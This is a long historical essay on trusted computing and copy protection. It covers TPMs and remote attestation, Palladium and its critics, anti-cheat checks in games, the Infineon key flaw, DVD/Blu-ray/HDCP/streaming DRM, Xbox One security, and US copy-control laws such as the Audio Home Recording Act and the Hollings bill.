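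Five years after its release, Windows 11 runs on more than 70% of Windows PCs, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). Its share among users of the games shop Steam passed 70% in June 2026 (Hales, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*, 2026). Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) puts Windows 10's remaining share at 16.9% of Windows PCs, while StatCounter, which measures website visits, puts it at about 30%.

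It is even less clear how many computers the requirements shut out. The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that 240 million PCs could become waste because they could not run Windows 11. In November 2025 a senior Dell executive said about 500 million PCs could not upgrade, and about as many could but hadn't. The TPM requirement is only partly responsible, because Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, which excludes some computers that have TPM 2.0. When the software company Lansweeper examined about 30 million business computers in 2021, just over half met the TPM requirement and only 44% had an approved processor.

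### Palladium and its critics

The controversy had begun long before these requirements. In June 2002 Microsoft revealed Palladium, a plan for a protected area within Windows that would rely on new hardware. Programs in this area could store data that the rest of the computer couldn't read, and prove to a remote server that they had not been altered. Film and music companies wanted something like this before they would sell their work to PC owners. Microsoft presented Palladium as a security measure, and early publicity suggested that it would help against viruses and spam.

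Anderson asked whose security it would improve. He argued that it would shift control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software, and he worried more about competition than about films. His example was a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with a free rival. In 2003 the firm only had to install the new program, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents that only approved software could open, it would need permission from each of them. Economists had estimated that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. On that theory, a company such as Microsoft, with few new customers left to win, had a strong reason to make switching more expensive.

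He also feared remote censorship. Once programs routinely fetched lists of files that they must not open, a court could order a defamatory document added to the lists, and a dictator's secret police could add everything a dissident had written. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made a similar case in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). He renamed the technology "treacherous computing" and warned that people might be unable to run free operating systems.

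Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had a narrower complaint. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he accepted that the hardware would improve security and corrected some rumours about it. Nothing in the specification stopped a computer from running any particular program or operating system, and IBM researchers had already published software for using the chip with Linux. He objected to remote attestation because it could expose changes that owners had deliberately made to their own computers.

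Some banks at the time insisted that customers use Microsoft's browser. Customers could set a different browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank could not tell. Programmers had also worked out how Windows file servers communicate and written Samba, a free replacement. Schoen argued that such competition depends on the other side being unable to verify what software someone runs. If a bank could demand an attestation, its customers would have to use the approved browser or find another bank.

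### Owner override, the off switch and anonymity

Schoen's remedy was the "owner override", an idea that first appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner who was physically at the computer could make it produce an attestation describing software of her choice, whatever was actually running. A virus could not do this, so the bank would still detect changes that she didn't know about. An employer could still check its staff's computers, because it owned them.

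Schoen acknowledged that, with an override, nobody could use attestation to stop cheating in online games, and a research project that borrowed volunteers' computers could not be sure that the volunteers returned honest results. He thought this acceptable because ordinary PCs could not offer these assurances anyway. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted, and the TPM never acquired the feature. This is understandable because an attestation that the owner can falsify is useless to anyone who wants to hold the owner to a rule.

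A lawyer writing for the Stanford CIS (2003), a centre for internet law, instead considered a rule to stop companies from using attestation to shut out competitors. He could not decide which remedy was better. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because a company could disguise an anti-competitive reason as a security reason.

The industry usually replied that attestation was voluntary. Owners could decline to send an attestation or switch off the TPM, and most early TPMs came switched off. But Anderson predicted that by 2008 owners might find it intolerable to turn the system off, because protected files and bank accounts would stop working. Schoen wrote that the right to refuse is worth little if everyone you deal with insists on an attestation.

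The engineers made progress on a separate problem, privacy. Every TPM has a permanent key, which could identify its computer everywhere, much like Intel's serial number. The first solution was a trusted company that would check the permanent key and issue temporary ones, but that company could track everyone. In 2004 Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard published direct anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which one it is.

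In outline, the TPM chooses a secret number *f*, and an issuer, such as the manufacturer, signs *f* without seeing it. When a website asks for proof, the TPM proves mathematically that it holds a signed secret, without revealing the secret or the signature. It also sends a pseudonym, *B*<sup>*f*</sup>, calculated in a kind of arithmetic that keeps anyone from feasibly working out *f*. If *B* is derived from the website's name, the site gets the same pseudonym on every visit, and other sites get different ones that they can't link to it. If *B* is random each time, even one site can't link two visits.

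The scheme also allows revocation. If someone extracts *f* from a TPM and publishes it, a website can calculate *B*<sup>*f*</sup> for each published secret and reject any visitor whose pseudonym matches. The website can't check for a stolen secret that the thief keeps private, though it might detect the theft if a pseudonym appears suspiciously often.

The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme, but Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) later showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that corrupt administrators could defeat its privacy protections, and proposed a repair. Chen had helped design the original scheme. In *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found that protocols could meet the existing definitions of security and still be insecure. Even a flawless version would not have answered Schoen's objection, because a bank that cannot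 identify a customer can still refuse anyone who uses a browser it doesn't approve.

### Attestation comes to online games

Most of the early predictions did not come true on PCs. Microsoft renamed Palladium in 2003 and had dropped most of it by the time Vista appeared, though it kept BitLocker, the main remaining part. Office documents still open in rival programs, people still install Linux, and film companies found other ways to protect their films. By 2015 Stallman himself had concluded that the TPM was a "total failure" as a platform for attestation in copy protection, and he saw no immediate reason to leave it out of a computer.

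The list of approved fingerprints was hard to maintain because PCs come in a huge number of combinations of hardware and software, and every update changes some of the values. A company that manages its own computers can keep its list current more easily, and Microsoft offered such customers an attestation service, described in *Control the health of Windows devices*. The company doing the checking usually owns the machines, so the critics had little to object to.

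Stallman later changed his mind. In a note dated 2022 but added in March 2023, he wrote that TPM 2.0 supports remote attestation and that the threat has become "terrifyingly real". His best example was a check Google offers app makers to confirm that an Android phone runs an official version of the system. Because of this check, some banking apps do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This closely resembles Schoen's story about the bank and the browser.

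Attestation became a requirement for ordinary PC users through games. Cheating programs, which can for example show a player opponents through walls, often hide by altering the operating system. In *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), the publisher Activision announced that the PC version of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* would require TPM 2.0 and secure boot. From the game's launch that November, Microsoft's servers would verify these settings remotely, because a cheat can falsify a check that runs only on the player's own PC.

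Activision tightened the rules in June 2026. Players whose PCs fail the check are now limited to one playlist in each of two games, and can play only with one another, according to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* for Season 04 (2026). If one member of a group fails, the whole group is treated as failing. Activision admits that some PCs fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, which only the manufacturer can fix. *Battlefield 6* resumed strict enforcement of its TPM 2.0 requirement in August, taiga (2026) reports in a Japanese article. The next *Call of Duty*, released in October, also required TPM 2.0 and secure boot for online play, according to BottleneckPC's *Modern Warfare 4 PC Requirements* (2026).

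Riot Games rewards players whose PCs meet six security conditions. Its anti-cheat program normally starts with the computer, but on those PCs it can wait to load until it is needed, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

It is hard to say how well any of this works. Activision reported in *Ready for Launch* (2025) that nearly 99% of games in the trial period were free of cheaters. But the figure is the publisher's own, the trial took place before remote attestation began, and Activision had improved its other detection systems at the same time. Claims later spread that players could bypass the check. According to Techopedia, Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

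The critics' case is also weakest for games. Schoen had listed preventing cheating among the real benefits of attestation, and a player who dislikes the check on her own PC may be glad that her opponents have to pass it. The check harms people who do not cheat but have an old or unusual machine. Some Linux users turn off secure boot to run Linux and Windows on one PC, and this alone shuts them out of *Battlefield 6*.

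Such checks may soon spread beyond games. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a feature that lets any Windows 11 program ask whether a PC meets eight security conditions, including TPM 2.0. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Adobe, the password manager 1Password and a maker of exam software are testing it before a wider release in 2027. None of them has announced that it will lock out PCs that fail. Microsoft plans to raise the standard with each new version, so a computer that passes today may fail later even if its owner changes nothing.

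### China and Germany

Governments had a complaint similar to the owner's. At a meeting in Berlin, Anderson imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and the other to turn off every PC there. He admitted that he was exaggerating slightly. The TPM has no function for shutting down a country's PCs, but a country that depends on foreign companies to approve its software gives them a great deal of power.

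China built an alternative to the TPM. Its 1999 rules on commercial encryption barred the sale of foreign encryption products without official approval, which in practice kept standard TPMs out of many computers sold there. Lenovo sold PCs with a Chinese security chip from the mid-2000s, and in 2007 the authorities published a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module, a national equivalent that uses Chinese ciphers.

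The two sides later moved closer together. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers choose among ciphers, including the Chinese ones, and Chinese companies now make TPM 2.0 chips. Microsoft can also approve certain special-purpose and custom-ordered PCs without a working TPM. China therefore got much of the same technology, but with its own ciphers and suppliers.

In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of American surveillance, the newspaper *Die Zeit* reported on internal German government papers that judged Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 unsuitable for federal agencies. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security denied that it was warning the public against Windows 8, and said the combination could make some users safer. But for the government and operators of critical infrastructure, it saw a loss of control over both the operating system and the hardware. It worried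 that manufacturers' errors could leave a computer permanently unusable, and that saboteurs might exploit the same mechanisms.

German officials had asked for much the same things as the EFF. They wanted owners to be able to decide whether to use the TPM and to keep full control of it. Germany did not ban the module or develop a national replacement like China's. Infineon, one of the largest TPM makers, is German, which may have made the hardware itself easier to accept.

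### The Infineon flaw

In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that many of Infineon's chips had been producing weak keys since at least 2012. A common type of key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. To save time, Infineon's software chose them from too small a set, so someone who knew only the public key could sometimes calculate the private one. The researchers estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a key of the usual length, which is enough to protect most individuals but not a bank or a ministry. The affected products had passed official security certification.

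The same software was in the TPMs of several large PC brands, in login devices and in national identity cards. Estonia had about 750,000 vulnerable cards. It suspended their certificates in early November, and holders had to renew them online or in person. The researchers had warned Infineon in February, so manufacturers had eight months to prepare fixes before the details came out.

Repairing a PC took more work than an ordinary update. Owners needed new TPM firmware from their computer's maker, and the update did not fix keys the chip had already generated. They had to find and replace those keys and tell everyone who relied on the old ones. For a company with thousands of laptops, this was a lot of work.

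### Cheap, useful and dormant

The TPM may have spread because it was cheap, served its owner, and lay dormant for years before anything required it. Its price clearly helped. A TPM chip added perhaps a few dollars at most to the cost of a computer, and a TPM inside the processor adds almost nothing, so PC makers had little reason to object to the price. A programmed Clipper chip cost $26.

The TPM's usefulness explains its adoption in offices better than in homes. Companies and the Defense Department wanted to encrypt laptops that employees might lose, and the TPM made this convenient. Few home users asked for one, and for years many had a TPM that was switched off or that they had never heard of. They got it because Intel and AMD built it into processors and Microsoft required it in new PC models. Microsoft's power over PC makers probably did more to put TPMs in homes than any benefit home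 users could see.

The long delay is the most persuasive part of this history. Nineteen years passed between the first ThinkPads with a TPM and the release of Windows 11, and another four before *Call of Duty* required attestation. During that time the warnings seemed to have been wrong, and even Stallman became less worried. By the time games used the TPM against some owners' wishes, most players already had one, and a publisher could accept losing the rest. Activision describes the group that fails its check as small.

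No one seems to have planned this. Microsoft wanted Palladium to do much more, much sooner, but gave up most of it amid public hostility and practical difficulties. The critics may therefore have helped the TPM spread by delaying the uses that people most disliked. Leaving the chip dormant was also not enough where buyers distrusted the suppliers. China preferred its own chip, though it could have had the same cheap and useful one in the same years.

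The TPM also had no single key holder for opponents to attack. Several companies made the modules, each company vouched for its own modules, and no agency kept a copy of everyone's keys. Remote attestation is changing this for games, because *Call of Duty* relies on Microsoft's servers to decide which PCs pass. If other developers adopt the new Windows check, Microsoft will also set the standard for programs other than games.

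## Copy protection in disc players, displays and game consoles

Film studios got copy protection into almost every DVD player without any law requiring it. They released films only in a protected format, and a company that wanted to build a player had to sign a licence to get the decryption keys. The studios later used the same method to get protection hardware into Blu-ray players, televisions and phones. It gave them strong control over manufacturers but did little to stop pirates, who had an easy way to copy DVDs by the end of 1999. Game consoles have a better record, and Microsoft's Xbox One resisted hackers for more than twelve years.

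### The DVD licence

Movie studios began to consider selling films in digital form in the early 1990s. Videotape loses quality with each copy, but a digital copy is as good as the original. According to *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, the studios were reluctant to release digital films until they had a safeguard against copying. *RealNetworks v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009), a ruling by the federal district court for the Northern District of California, records that electronics and computer companies also wanted a common disc format, but only with protection that added little to the cost of their products.

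In 1996 the three industries settled on the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on the disc. Each licensed player contains keys that decrypt it. The first films came out on DVD in 1997.

Manufacturers had to keep the keys secret and make sure films could not pass from the disc drive to a recording device. Since 1999 the DVD Copy Control Association has issued the licences. Film companies hold five of the twelve seats on its board, electronics makers three and computer makers three. Applicants can't negotiate the terms, and they receive the technical specifications only after signing. If a licensee sells a product that breaks the rules, the association can ask a court to take it off the market. More than 300 companies had signed by 2009.

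Buyers accepted copy protection on DVDs because the discs played normally in licensed players. They were less willing to accept DIVX, a rival system from 1998 that lasted about a year. Its discs stopped working 48 hours after the first viewing unless the customer paid again.

CSS failed in September 1999, when Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted keys from a licensed software player for Windows. The evidence in court suggested that Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. His program, DeCSS, made unencrypted copies almost identical to the originals. Within months, hundreds of websites offered the program.

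The association could not repair the damage. In principle the studios could have left one player's key off future discs, but CSS used the short 40-bit keys that American export rules favoured, and programmers soon found ways to do without the stolen key. A stronger cipher would have required new players, because the old ones could not have read discs that used it.

### The law against circumvention

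The studios therefore relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress had passed in 1998. Its anti-circumvention rule has three parts:

- Nobody may circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls *access* to a copyrighted work.
- Nobody may make or distribute tools designed mainly for that purpose.
- Nobody may make or distribute tools designed mainly to defeat a measure that prevents *copying* or protects another right of the copyright owner.

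The act has exceptions for encryption research and for making programs work together, among other things. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people from the first ban if it would keep them from lawful uses, but these exemptions do not cover toolmakers.

In January 2000, eight studios used the second ban to sue Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers and had posted DeCSS on its website with an article about it. The trial judge ruled against him, rejecting as spurious the argument that CSS could not be an "effective" measure if a teenager had broken it. He also considered it irrelevant whether DeCSS was written to play films on Linux. The Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech under the Constitution, but still upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. It also rejected the argument that people who buy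 a DVD have the copyright owner's permission to decrypt it. The court read the exemption as covering people with authority to decrypt a disc, not those who only have permission to view it.

Later cases extended this beyond hackers to companies. In 2004 a judge in California barred 321 Studios from selling software that made backup copies of DVDs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) reports that she rejected the company's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

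RealNetworks had paid about $30,000 for a CSS licence. Its program RealDVD saved a film to a computer's hard disk, still encrypted, so that the owner could watch it without the disc. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Patel of the Northern District of California blocked sales. She held that a measure is effective if it stops the average consumer in ordinary use, even if many experts have broken it. She also accepted that copying one's own DVD as a backup may well be fair use, but Congress had outlawed the sale of tools for doing so, and she left it to Congress to change that balance. RealNetworks settled the next year and agreed to keep the product off the market and pay $4.5 million of its opponents' legal costs, according to Copyright and Technology's *MPAA Wins Settlement in RealDVD Case* (2010).

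The association could also enforce its licence through contract law, without the DMCA. Kaleidescape sold home servers that stored a customer's DVDs. The association sued it for breach of contract and lost in 2007, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2009. In a statement in DVD CCA's *News Archive*, the association's lawyer said the association would seek an order forcing Kaleidescape to comply.

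The rule protects copyrighted works and does not forbid breaking locks in general. In 2004 two other appeals courts rejected attempts to use it against makers of compatible printer cartridges and garage-door remotes. American law also did not apply in Norway, where courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. Corley had to remove DeCSS, but anyone who wanted the program could still find it.

### One copy for everyone

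In the 2002 paper *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers explained why technical protection would keep failing in this way. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from discs passed among friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will always get any widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them.

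Suppose that only one buyer in a million can extract a film, and that ten million people buy it. On average, ten will succeed. If their chances are independent, the probability that nobody succeeds is about *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or 1 in 22,000. The other buyers need no skill, because they can download the extracted copy. Protection for a film therefore has to hold on every device, since protection that works on 99.9999% of devices may be little better than none.

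Biddle and colleagues also asked how far each break spreads. If someone who defeats one player can give others a method that works on theirs, the system suffers from "break once, break everywhere", and they gave CSS as the standard example. A system that forces attackers to start again with each device is much stronger, but even that helps only if copies travel slowly, because a pirate has to extract a popular film just once.

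They concluded that a seller who competes with free copies has to offer low prices and convenience, and that stricter protection can drive customers away by making the legal product worse than the pirated one. This proved largely right for music, and Apple dropped copy protection from the songs in its online shop in 2009. The film industry instead tried to build protection that it could repair.

### Blu-ray and replaceable keys

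The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) arrived in 2006 with Blu-ray and its short-lived competitor HD DVD. Its designers expected some players to leak their keys, so they gave the licensor a way to revoke those keys on future discs.

A system with eight players illustrates the principle. The players form one group of eight, which splits into two groups of four, then four pairs, then eight single players. Each group has its own key, and each player holds the keys of every group it belongs to. Normally a disc carries the film's key encrypted once, for the group of eight. If player 3 leaks its keys, new discs carry the film's key encrypted three times instead, once for players 5 to 8, once for players 1 and 2, and once for player 4. Every other player can still play these discs. The number of encrypted copies needed to exclude one player grows slowly, from three for eight players to about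 30 for a billion. AACS uses a more efficient version of the same idea.

Hackers began to publish keys for individual discs around the end of 2006, and the first player key, from a software player for PCs, appeared online in February 2007. Many customers had the same version with the same keys, so revoking the keys could not target only the person who had leaked them. EFF pointed out that the licensor, AACS LA, was making every user of the affected programs upgrade or be unable to play new discs. AACS LA described the upgrade as a straightforward online update.

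The update took three months. The licence slowed the process, and the software companies had to reorganise their programs as well as change the keys, because attackers could have found new keys in the same place. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), an April post from the university's centre for technology policy, said that the studios had reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. It predicted that attackers would extract keys from the new software within a month or so. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that attackers had broken the updated system by 18 May, four days before the first discs that revoked the old keys were due in shops.

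AACS was an improvement on CSS because the licensor could keep issuing new keys, which pirates then had to find. But revocation works only on discs pressed afterwards, so it could not protect films already on sale or recall copies already extracted. 4K discs, which came out in 2016, use a new version of AACS that relies on Intel's SGX on PCs, so newer PCs without SGX cannot play them.

### A master key for every screen

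Encrypting a disc is of little use if someone can record the picture on its way to the television. Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), introduced in 2000, encrypts that link. The player and the screen first check that both hold valid keys, which also shows that their makers have signed Intel's licence. Makers of televisions and monitors therefore had to sign it too, although they sold no films.

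HDCP had a revocation list for devices with compromised keys. HDCP's weakness was that it derived all device keys from one secret master key through fairly simple arithmetic. In 2001 researchers warned that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the master key. In September 2010 somebody published the master key anonymously, and Intel confirmed it was genuine.

The revocation list was now useless against a determined manufacturer, which could create as many new valid keys as it liked. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that the leak destroyed both of HDCP's protections (quoted in Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*). An eavesdropper could work out the key for a connection, and a valid key no longer proved that a device had a licence.

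The leak had less immediate effect on piracy than DeCSS did. According to a report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), anyone exploiting the leak would probably need custom hardware, whereas DeCSS was a program anyone could download. There were also easier ways to copy a Blu-ray film.

Intel could not withdraw the master key without cutting off screens that people already owned. TechSpot reported that Intel pointed instead to the several hundred licensed companies that would keep using HDCP, and to the DMCA for dealing with the rest. The longer-term remedy was a new version with different cryptography, which Intel had begun to introduce in 2008. Film companies later required this version for 4K, so some early 4K televisions, which had only the old one, could not show protected 4K films.

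### Streaming and hardware levels

Streaming services apply the same kind of pressure in graded steps. Most of them protect films with Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady or Apple's FairPlay. At Widevine's lowest level, L3, ordinary software decrypts the film. At the highest, L1, a protected part of the device's processor handles both the keys and the picture, so the main operating system never has the decrypted film. PlayReady similarly has a software level, SL2000, and a hardware level, SL3000, which Microsoft added in 2015.

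In 2013 MovieLabs, a research company owned by the large studios, published the protections the studios wanted for 4K films. These included keys held in hardware, the newer version of HDCP, and a design in which breaking the protection on one film does not unlock the next. Streaming services generally follow such terms by sending 4K only to devices with hardware protection. Other computers and phones still get the film, but at a lower resolution. This is less disruptive than a blank screen, and most people affected probably never learn why it happens.

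The software levels have failed repeatedly. The researcher David Buchanan announced in January 2019 that he had broken Widevine L3, and a Polish security company later did the same for PlayReady's software protection on Windows. Researchers have also defeated the hardware levels of particular products, and 4K copies of new series regularly appear on pirate sites.

The key holder can respond much faster than with discs. A device has to ask a server for a licence to each film, so the service can refuse a compromised model or reduce its resolution the same day, though it may not want to. In 2022 three French researchers, Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque, found that several large services still sent films to an old Android phone that no longer received security updates. The researchers could extract those films, though only in low resolution. The services seem to have accepted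 this weakness to keep customers with old phones.

### Why the studios kept it

By 2010 pirates could copy DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and the master key for the link to the screen was public. The studios still kept all three systems, and the lawsuits involving RealNetworks and Kaleidescape are the best clue to why. Both were established companies that could not have hidden from a court, and both wanted to sell DVD owners a more useful player than the studios would allow. The licence let the studios decide what players could do, including whether they would play a disc from another region. Critics of CSS had said from the start that this control was its real purpose.

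Encryption also gave the studios legal leverage, because the law against circumvention applies only if there is a technical measure to circumvent. Under Judge Patel's interpretation, even a thoroughly broken measure qualifies if it still stops ordinary customers. Intel also stressed legal protection in its 2010 reaction, when a spokesman told Fox News that HDCP relied on licensing agreements and on legal enforcement against those who broke them.

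The evidence that protection delayed copying long enough to matter is weaker. CSS lasted two and a half years, but Biddle and colleagues noted that it was broken very soon after home computers and internet connections became able to handle films, so perhaps nobody had much reason to attack it earlier. The 2007 AACS update did not delay copying. Still, a film earns much of its money soon after release, so a few weeks' delay on enough titles could pay for a system that costs the studios little.

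DVD sales brought the studios about $12.5 billion in 2007, eight years after DeCSS, which shows that a protection system can fail against experts without ruining the business that depends on it. The sales don't prove that CSS helped, because most customers might have bought their discs anyway.

### The Xbox One

Game consoles are the strongest evidence that hardware can resist tampering by its owner. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn their money from games, so widespread piracy threatens their business. They also design the processor, operating system and shop together, whereas the film studios depended on hundreds of licensees, any of which might make a mistake.

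Tony Chen, who worked on the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, explained its design in a 2019 talk. An attendee's account, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), says that Microsoft treated the owner as the attacker and trusted only the processor, not anything that came from the disc, the hard drive or even the memory. A separate security processor handled secure boot, and each key was available only at the start-up stage that needed it. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or $600, and did not try to stop an attacker with a semiconductor laboratory.

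The target makes sense because games differ from films. An extracted film plays on any computer, so one person's success can supply everyone, but a copied console game is of little use to someone whose console won't run it. Biddle and colleagues listed widely available devices that will play the copies among the requirements for a darknet, and locked consoles don't meet that requirement. Each would-be pirate has to defeat the protection on his own console, and few will spend $600 on that to save $60.

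Microsoft also planned for partial failures. The abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 RE//verse conference talk, describes separately protected layers of software whose keys changed with new versions, so that breaking one version did not break later ones. Only the small start-up program built into the chip could not be updated.

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and had not been cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years, according to Chen (2019) in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. Chen said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4 and called this a first in the history of consoles, but hackers had been running copied games on PlayStation 4s with older system software since 2018. The Xbox One's protection lasted longer. In 2024 a researcher published a way to run unapproved programs in one part of its system, but this did not enable piracy, and Microsoft fixed the flaw.

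The Xbox One's protection was not fully defeated until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the start-up program inside the chip. TechSpot reports that the attack gives complete control of the console and that Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for most people. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, so the protection lasted beyond the period when piracy could have cost much.

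The Xbox One's resistance to hacking may not be due to good engineering alone. Most of its games were also available for PCs, where they were easier to pirate. From 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a mode for running their own programs, which removed a legitimate reason for breaking into it. The PlayStation 4 sold far better and had more exclusive games, so it was a more attractive target.

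Sony's next console, the PlayStation 5, has fared worse. It came out in November 2020, and TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported in September that hackers had released a jailbreak that also runs the latest games. Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) reports that owners are now pirating games by the thousand. Barr thinks the effort intensified after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. He also expects most players not to bother, because breaking into a console takes more time and attention than buying a game.

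## Copy controls that US law required or tried to require

The DVD and Blu-ray licences bound only companies that wanted their products to play protected films. A law can bind every manufacturer, and between 1992 and 2003 American lawmakers and regulators tried four times to require copy controls in devices. The rules for digital audio recorders and analogue video recorders took effect. Both were narrow, and the affected industries had largely agreed to them in advance. A bill that covered nearly every digital device never reached a vote in the Senate, and a court struck down a rule for digital televisions eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply.

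### Digital audio recorders

Home digital tape recorders went on sale in Japan in 1987. Record companies and songwriters feared mass copying without loss of quality, as film studios would a few years later. Songwriters sued Sony in 1990, and Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

The act, now the U.S. Code chapter *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, forbids anyone to import, make or distribute a digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system uses codes in the music that indicate whether it is copyrighted and whether it is an original or a copy. A recorder will make any number of copies from an original, but it marks each one and will not copy a marked copy. The owner of a CD can therefore tape it for a friend, but the friend can't make a digital copy of that tape.

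Manufacturers pay a royalty on each recorder of 2% of their selling price, with the royalty normally between $1 and $8, and 3% on blank discs and tapes. Record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers share the money. In return, nobody may sue for copyright infringement over the sale of the recorders, or over consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music. A company that leaves out the copy controls can owe up to $2,500 per device.

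The act applies to a recorder only if the primary purpose of its recording function is to copy music for private use. This leaves out personal computers, which record all kinds of data.

### The Rio music player

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music. It played MP3 files, which take up about a twelfth as much space as the same music on a CD. Owners stored songs on a computer and copied them to the Rio by cable. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the large record companies, sued to stop sales because the Rio had no copy controls and Diamond paid no royalty.

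To count as a digital audio recording device under the act, the Rio had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The act defines such a recording as an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. A CD fits this definition, but a computer's hard drive doesn't because it also holds programs and documents. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that the act did not cover the Rio, which could copy only from a hard drive.

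The trial court had also let sales continue, but it had rejected this reading. It thought that excluding hard drives would "effectively eviscerate" the act, since any recorder could escape the rules if the music passed through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but thought Congress had apparently intended the loophole. He added that the required system would have achieved nothing in a Rio. MP3 files generally had no copyright codes, and the system's specification required recorders to treat music without codes as an original. The Rio could not send its songs to another device, so it allowed less copying than a recorder that obeyed the law.

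The drafters had considered new formats. A version of the bill in a 1992 U.S. Senate report covered sounds recorded "by any method now known or later developed". The same report acknowledged that some machines outside the definition would be technically able to copy music. Diamond gave the appeals court a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who said the computer industry would have fought the bill vigorously if it had covered computers. The statement is one side's evidence, but it fits the wording of the act. Leaving computers out was probably one of the concessions made to get the act passed, and the omission became important once people began to keep their music on computers.

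Apple's iPod, released in 2001, also took its music from a computer. The act is still in force, but it covers a kind of recorder that few Americans bought.

### Analogue video recorders

Congress imposed its second mandate in 1998, in the same act that outlawed circumvention tools. Since the mid-1980s, film companies had protected many videotapes with a signal from the company Macrovision. The signal doesn't affect a television, but it disrupts the circuit that a video recorder uses to adjust the strength of the incoming picture, so the copy is badly distorted. Before the act, manufacturers did not have to build recorders that reacted this way.

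Section 1201(k), in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1201* (2011), created that obligation. From April 2000, 18 months after the act became law, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder unless it either detected the signal and did not record, or made a distorted recording. Manufacturers also could not remove this response from models that already had it. The section exempted professional equipment and second-hand recorders. It also exempted recorders in the nearly extinct Beta format until US sales of them reached 1,000 in a year.

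The section also restricted copyright owners, so most viewers could keep taping what they had taped before. Owners could use the signal on videotapes and pay-per-view films, but not to stop people from taping free broadcasts or making a first copy of a programme on a subscription channel.

Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina said that industry had agreed on the Macrovision standard before Congress validated it. His statement is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2006), the record of a hearing he chaired in February 2002. Macrovision likewise credited the film, electronics and computer industries in its announcement, which appears in DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* (1998). Neither was neutral, because Hollings wanted a precedent for a much larger mandate and Macrovision was selling the technology.

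Their account is still believable, because even John Ashcroft, a senator who disliked mandates, accepted this one. He had written an amendment to ensure that the 1998 act did not force manufacturers to design products around any particular form of copy protection. In the Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), he described the rule for video recorders as a single, very limited exception. Orrin Hatch, who managed the bill in the Senate, added that the rule applied only to analogue technology and set no precedent for digital devices or software. Complying also cost little, because many recorders already responded as the rule required.

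New technology overtook the section before its main duty took effect. The first home recorders that stored television on a hard disk appeared in 1999, and the section did not cover them because it defined a video recorder as a device that records on tape in analogue form. The last known maker of VHS recorders, the Japanese company Funai, stopped production in 2016.

### The Hollings bill

Hollings wanted a rule that would also cover new products, so in March 2002 he and five other senators introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). The bill would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without approved security technology. It defined the term as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, makes them visible or audible, or retrieves them and passes them to something that does. Copyright protects most writing automatically,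 so a literal reading would include word processors and web browsers as well as music players.

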